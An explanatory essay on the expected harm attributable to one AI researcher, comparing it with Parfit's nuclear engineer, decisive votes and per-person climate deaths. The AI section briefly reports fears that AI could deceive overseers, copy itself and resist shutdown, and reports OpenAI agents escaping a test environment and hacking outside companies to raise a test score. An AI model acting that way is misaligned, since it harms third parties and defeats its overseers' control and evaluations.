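# One AI contributor's expected harm: the chance of being decisive multiplied by the stakes

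## What the calculation says and why it is made about AI workers

The expected harm of an action is the harm it might do multiplied by the chance that it does that harm. Suppose that one researcher's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected harm of that work is one millionth of 8.3 billion, or about 8,300 deaths.

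The figure of 8,300 deaths is an average over all the ways events could unfold, not a forecast that 8,300 people will die. In nearly all of them, humanity survives or dies out just as it would have if the researcher had chosen another career. Those cases add no deaths to the calculation, while a very few add 8.3 billion. Philosophers disagree about how much weight the person deciding should give such an average.

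### The terms of the calculation

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50, although it never pays exactly $50. Expected harm is the same sum with only the harms counted. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, gives the example of a 0.002% chance of saving a million lives, which is equivalent in expectation to saving 20. If one could repeat the attempt many times, one would save an average of 20 lives per attempt.

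A contributor, in what follows, is a researcher, engineer, team or lab whose work helps to develop advanced AI. A contributor is decisive if the outcome would have been different had they acted otherwise, as a voter is when an election turns on a single ballot. The risk shift is the change in the probability of catastrophe that one contributor makes, compared with what would happen without them. In symbols:

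expected deaths = (p₁ − p₀) × N

Here p₁ is the probability of extinction if the contributor does the work, p₀ is the probability if they do not, and N is the number of people who would die. The bracket is the risk shift. The background level of danger does not affect the result. If the chance of extinction is 10% without this contributor and 10.0001% with them, the expected deaths from extinction rise from 830,000,000 to 830,008,300. If the chance starts at 1% and shifts by the same amount, they rise from 83,000,000 to 83,008,300. Two people can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about how dangerous AI is and still agree on the 8,300 additional expected deaths, provided they agree about the shift.

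The comparison with "what would happen without them" includes what colleagues and competitors would do in the contributor's absence. An engineer whom an employer could quickly replace with someone just as good may therefore shift the risk very little. In the simplest version of the example, the risk shift equals the chance of being decisive, because humanity dies out as a result of this person's work in one case out of a million and the work makes no difference in the other 999,999. But a contributor might also prevent extinction by finding a flaw that everyone else would have missed. Someone with three chances in a million of causing extinction and two in a million of preventing it has the same risk shift of one in a million, but a five in a million chance of being decisive.

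Humanity can die out only once, so nobody could repeat this gamble until the results approached the average, as a casino can with roulette. Anyone who uses the average to make a single choice needs some further reason to rely on it.

The calculation also applies only if AI could cause extinction, and some of the people who build AI think it could. The first reason given in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* is misuse, because AI could make it much easier to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. Developers also worry that a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In the worst case, AI improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain, until the systems are too capable for anyone to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts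 the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and now sits on its board, expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment. He adds that "most people could die", though that would fall short of extinction. Skeptics suspect that companies talk this way partly to make their products seem all-powerful.

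### Parfit's nuclear engineer

The reasoning predates the worry about AI. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, set it out in a short letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, printed in 1981 under the heading *Correspondence*. He was answering Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius, who had written one essay together, and Allen Buchanan, who had written another. They had claimed that an act utilitarian, someone who always tries to maximize expected utility, should ignore very tiny chances. Such a person would then have no reason to vote, to support a revolutionary movement or to contribute to many other public goods.

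Parfit replied with a calculation about elections, in which the number of people affected makes up for how small the chance is. He then addressed the objection that it is irrational to consider very tiny chances. He allowed that this may be so when an act can affect only a few people, but only because so little is at stake. If an act has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally killing one person, it "may be irrational to give any thought" to that chance. He then imagined being a nuclear engineer whose work had the same chance of killing a million people. On the claim that it would be irrational to consider that chance, he wrote, "This is not what most of us believe," and he left it to his opponents to show that most of us are wrong.

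Parfit conceded only that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person. He did not commit himself to saying that it is irrational, or say that one is free to run the risk. That risk amounts to a millionth of an expected death, while the engineer's amounts to exactly one expected death. The AI contributor in the running example faces the same odds as the engineer, with 8,300 times as many lives at stake.

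Parfit also distinguished tiny chances from tiny benefits. Nobody can plausibly claim that a very tiny chance is no chance, but one can plausibly claim that an act gives no benefit when it gives each of many people a benefit too small to notice. Parfit thought the claim about benefits was mistaken, but he granted that refuting it takes an argument. The AI contributor's case involves a tiny chance, because everyone will notice the bad outcome if it happens.

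Three years later, Parfit (1984) returned to the engineer in a section of *Reasons and Persons* titled "Ignoring Small Chances". He kept the two questions almost word for word, but where the letter had then shifted the burden of proof, the book asserts that we believe, "rightly, that such chances ought to be considered." He also adds a second case. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored every chance at or below one in a million, and that each of the many components in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that caused a catastrophe. With many reactors and many components, it would not take many days to run the risk a million times. Parfit doesn't specify how many reactors or components, but a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk 100,000 times a day. After ten days, if the failures are independent of one another, the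 chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

Parfit draws a general rule from these cases: "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." He says the same about chances that people take very many times. Ignoring small chances in either situation is the third mistake in his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

High stakes and repetition are separate reasons not to ignore small chances, and they do not support the AI calculation equally well. The reactor example is more compelling, because ignoring the small chance that each component fails leads to a predictable disaster. But that example depends on repetition. A lone contributor who changes the risk of extinction once, by one in a million, is in the same position as the single engineer, and in the engineer's case Parfit relies on what most people already believe. Whether thousands of AI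 workers together resemble the reactor case depends on how their separate changes to the risk combine.

The engineer example, taken alone, supports giving a tiny chance some thought, but not giving it its full arithmetical weight. One can think an engineer reckless for never considering a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths without thinking that chance exactly as bad as one certain death. Parfit makes the stronger claim that each tiny chance should go into the calculation as "just what it is", and the figure of 8,300 depends on that claim. Chappell defends it too, and holds that ignoring a 0.002% chance of a million deaths would be morally akin to ignoring twenty certain ones. John Broome takes a similar view of climate change in *A small chance of disaster*. He argues that the option most likely to turn out best may still be the wrong one if it carries a small chance of a great disaster,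 and that expected utility theory is the right way to manage that uncertainty.

### Why people now put the question to individual workers

Parfit's chapter grew out of what he called many-person Prisoner's Dilemmas. In these situations, each person does better by looking after their own interests, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so, and any one person can claim that a single act makes no difference. By the summer of 2026 journalists were using the term for the AI industry, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

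A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace the automated development of AI. The letter had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to figures reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the evening of July 28.

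The statement does not mention extinction, gives no probabilities and does not call for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that its authors were soft-pedaling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about the survival of civilization, the bridge would close immediately. Some of the personal comments under the letter go further than the shared text. In a copy of the comments that akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28, Swante Scholz of Google worries that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make existential risks much more likely. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta wrote that every individual has an impact and a responsibility. Most of the others wrote instead about coordination between companies and states, including an Anthropic employee who wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

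The same copy lists Jacob Coxon of Anthropic among the signers. On September 8 Coxon announced his resignation in posts on X. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

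*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Coxon asking fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to call for different conditions. In the calculation, "it's happening anyway" is a claim about p₀, that the danger would be just as great without me, so my risk shift is zero. Parfit's engineer example does not rebut that excuse, because Parfit stipulates the engineer's chance of killing a million people. For an AI researcher, somebody has to estimate that chance, and Coxon's appeal contains no estimate. Forlini makes a related criticism, that Coxon offered no documents or specific incidents for the public or regulators to act on. His resignation, which he backed by giving up his Anthropic shares, is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence of how large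 the risk is, and weaker still of how much of it one researcher controls.

### The argument in numbered form

Neither Parfit nor the signers of the letter set out the argument about AI workers in full. Its steps are these:

1. A contributor's work changes the probability of human extinction, compared with what would happen without that contributor. In the running example the change is one in a million.
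2. The change is upward.
3. The stakes are vast: extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people.
4. Expected value is the right guide to choice under uncertainty, for tiny probabilities as well as large ones.
5. The expected harm that an act does to other people bears on whether one may do it.

The premises imply that the contributor's work carries an expected harm of about 8,300 deaths, and that this counts heavily against doing it. They don't show that the work is wrong overall, because they cover only harms. Someone like Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, will want to count the expected benefits too.

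Each premise is open to dispute. The first is false if others would do the same work just as fast, and even if it is true, nobody can measure the shift directly. The direction of the shift is also disputed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build AI may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. On that view, a careful developer could lower the risk, and the 8,300 would be the expected number of lives saved. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely and his statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland himself wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

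The figure of 8.3 billion lives is open to dispute, since it leaves out everyone who would have lived later and is too high for a catastrophe that spared some people. Some decision theorists reject the fourth premise. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a family of proposals that tell people to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. If one in a million falls below the cutoff, the contributor may treat the expected loss of 8,300 lives as zero, which Parfit called a mistake. The fifth premise connects the number to blame and permission. A critic could agree that a world without the extra one-in-a-million risk is better by 8,300 expected lives, and still deny that the researcher who adds the risk does anything comparable to killing 8,300 people.

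## The chance that one vote decides an election

Parfit stipulated the nuclear engineer's chance of causing a catastrophe, but people can use polls and past results to estimate the chance that one vote decides an election. That makes voting a better test of the reasoning, and Parfit's letter began with it.

### Parfit's formula

Parfit imagined a US presidential election in which one candidate, whom he called Superior, would be better for the country. The expected value of a vote for Superior is:

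(average benefit per American × number of Americans × chance of deciding the election) − cost of voting

The benefit is net of any harm that Superior's election would do, and the cost includes costs to other people as well as to the voter. Parfit used the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook's estimate that a vote had a one in 100 million chance of deciding the election. Multiplying that chance by the 200 million Americans at the time gives 2, so the expected value of the vote is twice the average benefit per American, minus the cost. If voting takes up $20 worth of somebody's time, the expected benefit exceeds the cost as long as Superior's election would be worth more than $10 to the average American. Parfit thought someone would have to be quite cynical to doubt that it would be.

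The formula applies to a voter who counts everyone's benefit equally. A voter who cared only about the $1,000 they stood to gain from Superior's victory would have an expected gain of a thousandth of a cent.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of one in 100 million. If the true chance were one in 100 billion, the vote would be worth only a five-hundredth of the average benefit, and hardly anyone would have reason to cast it on these grounds. Parfit acknowledged in a footnote that the chance is hard to estimate, and warned against assuming that every pattern of votes is equally likely.

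### Voters as coins

The simplest model treats each of the N other voters as a coin toss. Every coin has the same known probability p of landing on candidate A, and the tosses are independent. If N is even, one more vote matters only when the others tie exactly, which has the probability:

chance of a tie = C(N, N/2) × p^(N/2) × (1 − p)^(N/2)

Here C(N, N/2) is the number of ways of choosing which half of the voters support A. When p is exactly 50%, the formula comes to about √(2/(πN)). With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. This chance falls only with the square root of N, so an electorate 100 times as large has a tenth of the chance of a tie, while 100 times as many people stand to gain.

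If p is 51%, candidate A can expect 510,000 of the million votes, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 500. A tie requires A to fall 10,000 votes short, or 20 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. In general, the chance of a tie shrinks like 1/√N in an even race, but exponentially in N once either side has any fixed lead (*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, 2025).

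So the same model gives a chance of one in 1,250 or 10⁻⁹⁰, depending on a one-percentage-point difference in p. Polls cannot reliably measure support that finely, so a voter deciding whether to turn out does not know which number to use.

### When the vote share is uncertain

The remedy is to treat p itself as uncertain. Let f be the probability density of A's vote share, meaning that the chance of the share falling in any narrow band is the height of f there multiplied by the width of the band. The possible vote totals are 1/N apart, so an exact tie has a probability of about:

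chance of a tie ≈ f(1/2) / N

Averaging the coin model's chance of a tie over all values of p, weighted by f, gives the same result. Almost all of the average comes from values of p very near 50%, so f can be replaced by its height at that point. That height is then multiplied by the integral of the tie formula over p from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1/(N + 1). With a million voters, the coin model's chance of one in 1,250 holds only in a window about an eighth of a percentage point (0.00125) wide. Multiplying that chance by the width of the window gives one in a million.

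Suppose forecasters expect A to get 51% of the vote, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Then f(1/2) is about 17.6, and a voter in an electorate of a million has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of facing a tie. The coin model, with the same expected share of 51%, gave a chance of 10⁻⁹⁰. If the forecast were 60% with the same uncertainty, the chance would be about 1 in 13 billion.

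The size of the electorate cancels out of the expected benefit of a vote. If the better candidate is worth b to the average person and N people are affected, the total benefit is b × N. Multiplying this by the chance of being decisive, f(1/2)/N, gives b × f(1/2). Doubling the electorate halves that chance but doubles the number of people who gain. Counting children and other non-voters as well raises the result in proportion.

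The cancellation works only if f keeps roughly the same shape as the electorate grows. In the coin model with a known p, f narrows instead, because independent errors average out. Real forecasts also have errors that involve many voters at once, such as those caused by a scandal or by a group that pollsters fail to reach. These errors don't average out, however many people vote.

### The 2008 presidential election

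A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that one vote would decide it. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009) explains that a single vote could do so only if the voter's state was necessary for a majority in the Electoral College, where each state has a fixed number of votes, and the popular vote within that state was tied.

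One estimate of this chance used 10,000 simulations of a U.S. presidential election, based on a forecast from the latest polls. Each simulation gave a vote margin for every state and the District of Columbia. The forecast errors were correlated across states, so a national swing would move many states together. The chance that one vote in a state would be decisive was the product of two probabilities. The first was the share of simulations in which the state's electoral votes would be needed. The second was the chance of a tie in the state when its electoral votes were needed, estimated by fitting a curve to the average and spread of the state's vote margin in those simulations and taking the curve's density at zero.

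The average voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but the chance varied enormously between states. The last column below shows what a vote would be worth under Parfit's formula, before subtracting its cost, if electing the better candidate were worth $100 to each of about 300 million Americans.

| Where the voter lived | Chance of deciding the election | Expected benefit to the country |
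|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado | about 1 in 10 million | $3,000 |
| Average over all US voters | 1 in 60 million | $500 |
| New York, California or Texas | about 1 in a billion | $30 |
| District of Columbia | about 1 in 500 billion | 6 cents |

California had an 18% chance of being necessary, but if it was, the chance of a tie there was only one in 100 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being necessary, but if it was, the chance of a tie there was one in 70,000.

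There have been too few presidential elections to check such estimates by counting ties. But the forecasts behind them came within one percentage point of the result in 22 states and within three points in 39. This is good evidence for the estimates in close states and weaker evidence for those in lopsided states, which depend on how the forecast treats very large errors. Gelman and colleagues chose a curve that allows for unexpected shocks. Had they used an ordinary bell curve, the estimated chance of a decisive vote in the District of Columbia would have been 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵, more than 70 orders of magnitude lower. In Ohio, which was competitive, the same switch changed the estimate by only about a tenth.

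Ord (2023) argues in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that recounts spread the effect of a vote over many possible margins without substantively changing its expected size. This answers the objection that no large election can be decided by one vote because a margin that small would lead to a recount. Suppose recounts and legal challenges left the result in doubt over a range of 1,000 votes, and each extra vote in that range raised a candidate's chance of winning by a thousandth. The election would be about 1,000 times as likely to fall in that range as to be an exact tie, but one vote would make only a thousandth of the difference, so its expected effect would be about the same.

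### Brennan and Lomasky's objection and Barnett's reply

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky used the coin model to argue against voting to affect the result. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), they stressed that the chance of a tie falls sharply as soon as one candidate has a slight lead. Close races are common, but nobody expects a race to be exactly even, so on this view the stakes almost never make up for the small chance of deciding the election. They suggested that people vote to express their preferences instead.

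Another philosopher, Jason Brennan, quantified the objection in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). He imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, the number in 2004, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one vote is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the model. In Brennan's example, the coin model gives the trailing candidate a chance of winning below 10⁻²⁶⁵², far lower than one would expect in a close race. That is about as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Even with only 500,000 voters and the same narrow lead, the trailing candidate's chance is less than one in a trillion. Anyone who believed the model could predict the winner of nearly every election. Changing 50.5% to 50% in Brennan's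 example also raises the value of a vote to more than a million dollars.

This seems a decisive objection to the coin model, but it doesn't show that the true chance is large enough to matter. Barnett therefore also argues directly that it is, using only two assumptions about the forecast. The first is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The second is that if that candidate fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they trail by no more than ten percentage points.

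Suppose that a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning:

1. There is at least a 10% chance that the leader falls short of a majority.
2. There is therefore at least a 5% chance that the leader gets between 45% and 50% of the vote.
3. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote totals, and an exact tie is at least as likely as any of the others.
4. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million.

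If the underdog's chance of winning is u, the chance of being decisive is at least 10u/N, or at least 5/N in an even race. Barnett assumes that a coin flip or something similar settles a tie, so breaking a tie is worth only half the difference between the candidates. Voting is then worthwhile if the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting and the chance of being decisive is at least 1/N. For Brennan's $33 billion candidate, a chance of 1/N makes a vote worth about $135.

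Ord independently reached a similar result with a weaker assumption, that the forecast has a single peak. His lower bound is 2u/N, where u is the underdog's chance of winning. This is 1/N in an even race and a fifth of that if u is 10%. He also cites a 1985 election to which the coin model would have given almost no chance, in which control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with almost 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

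The weak point is the assumption about peaks. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, describe forecasts with two peaks. For example, a forecaster may not know whether pollsters have corrected for a hard-to-reach group. If they have, the leader will get about 52%, and if they haven't, about 48%, but 50% is unlikely either way. A terrorist attack just before polling day or a religious leader whose followers vote as a bloc could produce the same pattern.

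Liron and Enoch are right that a race can be close in the ordinary sense and still be unlikely to end in a tie. How much this matters depends on how precise the forecast is within each scenario. Suppose the two peaks are equally likely. If each has a standard deviation of half a point, f(1/2) is only about 0.03, far below the 5 that Barnett's bound gives for an even race. If each has a standard deviation of one point, f(1/2) is about 5.4 and the bound holds. The 2008 forecasts missed by a point or more in over half the states, so such low values of f(1/2) are probably uncommon. Liron and Enoch don't estimate how often these values occur, and they agree that the skeptics had dismissed voting too quickly.

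Neither bound guarantees a voter in a safe state much chance of being decisive, because both bounds approach zero as the underdog's chance of winning does. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, welcomes Ord's proof but notes that in California, where roughly 20 million people vote, the chance of a tied presidential vote is far below one in 20 million.

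### Harms with a trigger point

An election is one example of a decision with a threshold, a point at which one more act of the same kind changes the outcome. In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan applied the reasoning to thresholds in general, using the example of buying a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose a butcher reorders chickens in batches of 50. Then 49 of every 50 purchases have no effect, and the remaining one triggers an order for 50 more. A customer who doesn't know where in the cycle the purchase falls has a one in 50 chance of triggering that order. On average, the purchase leads to one more chicken being ordered, just as it would if the butcher reordered after every sale.

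Kagan's argument works for any threshold, not just 50. If the threshold is T purchases, each purchase has a one in T chance of triggering an effect of T chickens, so T cancels, just as the size of the electorate does. The expected effect of one act therefore equals the average effect of all such acts.

An election has only one threshold, whereas Kagan's thresholds recur every T purchases. Getting a chance of 1/N from a single threshold requires treating every possible total as equally likely, which means setting f equal to 1 in the density formula. But f(1/2) is well above 1 in a competitive election, which puts a vote's chance of being decisive well above 1/N, and it is nearly zero in a safe seat.

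Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, writing about climate change, doubt that a very small contribution must change the probability of harm at all. Their objection appeals to emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. Adding oil to an engine makes a breakdown less likely, but they find it implausible that adding one molecule lowers the chance by 1 in 10²⁵. If probabilities can be emergent too, a large quantity may affect the risk even though no tiny part of it does.

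Chappell (2022) replies with simple arithmetic in *Emergence and Incremental Probability*. Suppose that a large drop containing 10²³ molecules lowers the probability of failure by at least 1 in 100. If the molecules were added one at a time and each lowered the probability by less than 1 in 10²⁵, together they would lower it by less than 1 in 100. At least one molecule must therefore lower it by 1 in 10²⁵ or more.

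The reply shows that at least one molecule changes the probability, but not that any particular molecule does. Chappell accepts that the first molecule may change it much less than the average, in which case others must change it more. To apply the reply to one's own contribution, he must also assume that one has no special reason to think that contribution is far from a threshold. Kagan needs the same assumption.

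### The limits of the general claim

Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* defends most of Kagan's conclusion but shows that it is not true in every case. In one exception, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many flip their switches and to heaven if only finitely many do. A single flip cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making a difference.

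A more realistic exception is that some collective harms may have no threshold, because successive outcomes are hard to compare. Hedden imagines a torture machine on which each extra switch makes a victim's pain slightly more intense but also changes its type, between burning and throbbing. No switch makes the outcome definitely worse than the one before, but the last outcome is far worse than the first. He thinks climate change may be like this, since each small increase in emissions helps some people and hurts others.

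Flipping a switch here can still have a worse expected value, at least on one theory of how to choose between such outcomes. Suppose there are n people, and you think every number of others flipping, from none to all, is equally likely. Flipping then replaces a 1/n chance that nobody flips with a 1/n chance that everybody does, and leaves the probability of every intermediate outcome unchanged. That makes flipping worse, however you rank the two kinds of pain. This argument fails if you know exactly how many others will flip.

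Hedden discusses an objection by Mark Budolfson that also depends on this kind of knowledge. In the example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows these figures can be almost sure that sales will be nowhere near that threshold. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is therefore close to zero, although the average effect is not. Budolfson believes that actual supply chains have similar buffers.

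Hedden answers that a buffer moves the threshold without removing it, and that shoppers rarely know where it now is. Even experts in the chicken industry could not estimate how many sales it would take to change production over the long run. Hedden adds that small losses can affect later decisions about whether to stay in farming, so next year's output alone would not show the full effect. This seems a reasonable defense of Kagan's argument about chickens, but it makes the conclusion depend on evidence about the particular case. Hedden says that voting is different, because citizens can tell from the polls roughly how far away the threshold is.

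The chance that a contribution is decisive can depend on what the contributor knows. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) discusses Julia Nefsky's example of three people who want to buy granola bars for two starving hikers from a vending machine. The bars cost $4 each and the machine gives no change. One person has $5, another has $10 and the third has a quarter. The machine dispenses three bars for $15 and still only three for $15.25, so the quarter achieves nothing. If the third person had no idea how much money was already in the machine, the quarter would have a one in 16 chance of completing the price of another bar, even though the coin and the machine are the same.

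Hindriks (2021), in *The problem of insignificant hands*, objects that Kagan's approach would oblige people to contribute even when there is no chance of success. But if there is no chance, the expected benefit is zero, and the calculation gives no reason to contribute. Cases are harder when people don't know their chances because they haven't tried to find out. A Californian who avoids all political news might honestly believe that either party could win the state. Barnett distinguishes the beliefs voters have from those the evidence supports, and he bases his own calculation on what the evidence supports.

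The argument applies beyond elections only if, given the available evidence, it is uncertain whether the outcome will be close. In the formula, this means that the density at the threshold must not be negligible. An AI contributor who has good reason to think that humanity will survive by a wide margin, or that it is doomed whatever any one person does, is in the same position as a voter in a safe state, even with 8.3 billion lives at stake.

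## Deaths per person from greenhouse gas emissions

Greenhouse gas emissions are the best-developed case in which researchers have estimated the deaths attributable to one person's small part in a much larger harm. Central estimates for an average American's lifetime emissions range from about one-seventh of a death to one death. Researchers get these estimates either by dividing up the total harm or by estimating how much harm a small increase in emissions adds.

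### Dividing the total harm

The philosopher John Nolt used the first method in 2011, in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* As Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt took an average American born in 1960 and estimated that this person would emit one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases contributing to climate change by 2040. He supposed that two billion people would suffer or die from climate change over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two numbers gives one person:

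(1 / 2,000,000,000) × 2,000,000,000 people = 1 person

The answer is proportional to the number of victims, which is very hard to know. Nolt allowed that there might be more than two billion. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, criticizes campaigners who say that billions will die, and points out that death rates in the United States fell during the Great Depression even though people were miserable. Nolt's estimate is less exposed to that criticism because it counts suffering as well as death, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the average American kills one person.

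Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, proposes that one future person dies for every 1,000 tons of fossil carbon that people burn. This rule of thumb counts only deaths and is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Burning that much carbon produces roughly 3,700 tons of carbon dioxide, nearly three times what an average American emits in a lifetime, so the rule implies about a third of a death per American.

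Nolt's figure divides the total harm among those who contribute to it. Someone deciding whether to emit needs to know how much harm their own emissions would add, and the two are equal only if every tonne does the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that deaths D rise with the square of total emissions E, so that D = kE². The average tonne then causes kE deaths, but one more tonne causes about 2kE, or twice as many. If the harm leveled off at high emissions, one more tonne would cause fewer deaths than the average tonne.

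### Adding one tonne to a model

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated exactly that. The mortality cost of carbon is the number of extra deaths worldwide, between 2020 and 2100, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. Bressler started with DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that the economist William Nordhaus created. He added a damage curve, which gives the percentage increase in the death rate at each level of warming. The calculation is then:

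extra deaths per tonne = sum over all years of (increase in the death rate per degree × degrees of warming per tonne × deaths expected anyway)

The first term is the slope of the damage curve at that year's global temperature. Bressler surveyed 100 studies of climate and mortality, chose the three that came closest to meeting his criteria, and fitted a quadratic to their projections to produce the curve. It is nearly flat below 2 °C of warming, at around 100,000 excess deaths a year, and reaches more than four million by 4 °C.

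The same emissions therefore do more damage as the world warms. In Bressler's baseline scenario, in which warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100, an extra million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050, when the world is 2 °C warmer than before industrialization. Between 2096 and 2100, when it is 4 °C warmer, they cause 40. Between 2020 and 2100 they cause 226 in total, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. That is as much as 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes, so each American's emissions cause 0.29 deaths in expectation. The world average is 0.08 deaths per person, and India's is 0.03.

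These central estimates are very uncertain. In Bressler's low estimate, an average American's emissions save about 0.22 lives, because warming prevents more cold-related deaths than it causes heat-related ones. His high estimate is about 0.87 deaths. Bressler describes the low estimate as below the 10th percentile and the high one as above the 90th. He could not calculate an ordinary confidence interval because one of his three sources gives only a "highest" and a "lowest" projection, without probabilities.

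The curve covers only deaths from heat and cold. Bressler left out infectious disease, war, food shortages and flooding because he found too few usable projections, and he thinks including them would probably raise the figure. The curve also omits air pollution. According to *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026), greater exposure to air pollution is one of the main ways climate change damages health, but estimates of the monetary cost of a tonne of emissions still exclude it.

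### How the estimate has changed

Four years later, in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) replaced most parts of his earlier model and ran the new version 10,000 times, varying emissions, population, economic growth, the response of the climate and the damage. In each run, he counted the deaths with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide and subtracted the deaths without it. He used separate curves relating temperature to deaths for 184 countries instead of one curve for the whole world, based on Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021), *Estimates of country level temperature-related mortality damage functions*.

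| Estimate | Main assumption | Period | Tonnes per death | Average Americans per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 2021 | 4.1 °C of warming by 2100 | 2020–2100 | 4,434 | 3.5 |
| Bressler, 2021 | 2.4 °C of warming by 2100 | 2020–2100 | 9,318 | 7.3 |
| Bressler, 2025 | people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer | 2025–2300 | 7,309 | 5.7 |
| Bressler, 2025 | people stay as vulnerable to heat as they are now | 2025–2300 | 2,542 | 2.0 |

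The main 2025 estimate is 7,309 tonnes per death, compared with 4,434 in 2021. These figures understate the change because the newer one counts deaths over a much longer period. Only half of those deaths occur in the first 100 years, so it would take about 14,600 tonnes to cause one death by 2125. Over roughly comparable periods, a tonne now seems less than a third as deadly as it did in 2021.

Part of the reason is that forecasts of warming have come down. The median scenario in the 2025 model has just over 2 °C of warming by 2100, and the old baseline of 4.1 °C is above its 95th percentile. Bressler also now assumes that people will protect themselves better as their incomes rise, for example by buying air conditioners. That assumption alone lowers the estimated deaths by a factor of almost three. With it, the yearly deaths from ten million tonnes emitted in 2025 peak at seven in 2041 and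 then decline. Without it, they keep rising until they reach 17 in 2166.

In the new model, about 83% of the deaths are in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2% are in Europe. A few cold, rich countries benefit slightly. Emitting 713,000 tonnes would prevent one death in the countries that benefit and cause 99 in the others.

The country curves extend a 2017 study of regions with about 40% of the world's population, most of them relatively rich. Most of the projected deaths fall in places that the study covered poorly, which weakens the evidence for them. The Point's *We can finally measure the damage each new coal, gas or oil project* describes a tool, released in September 2026, that traces damage from individual fossil fuel projects. Its makers are more cautious and count heat deaths only in Europe, because they have not found research on other regions that meets their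 standard. They link the 876 million tonnes of emissions from Australia's Scarborough gas project to 484 heat-related deaths in Europe by 2100.

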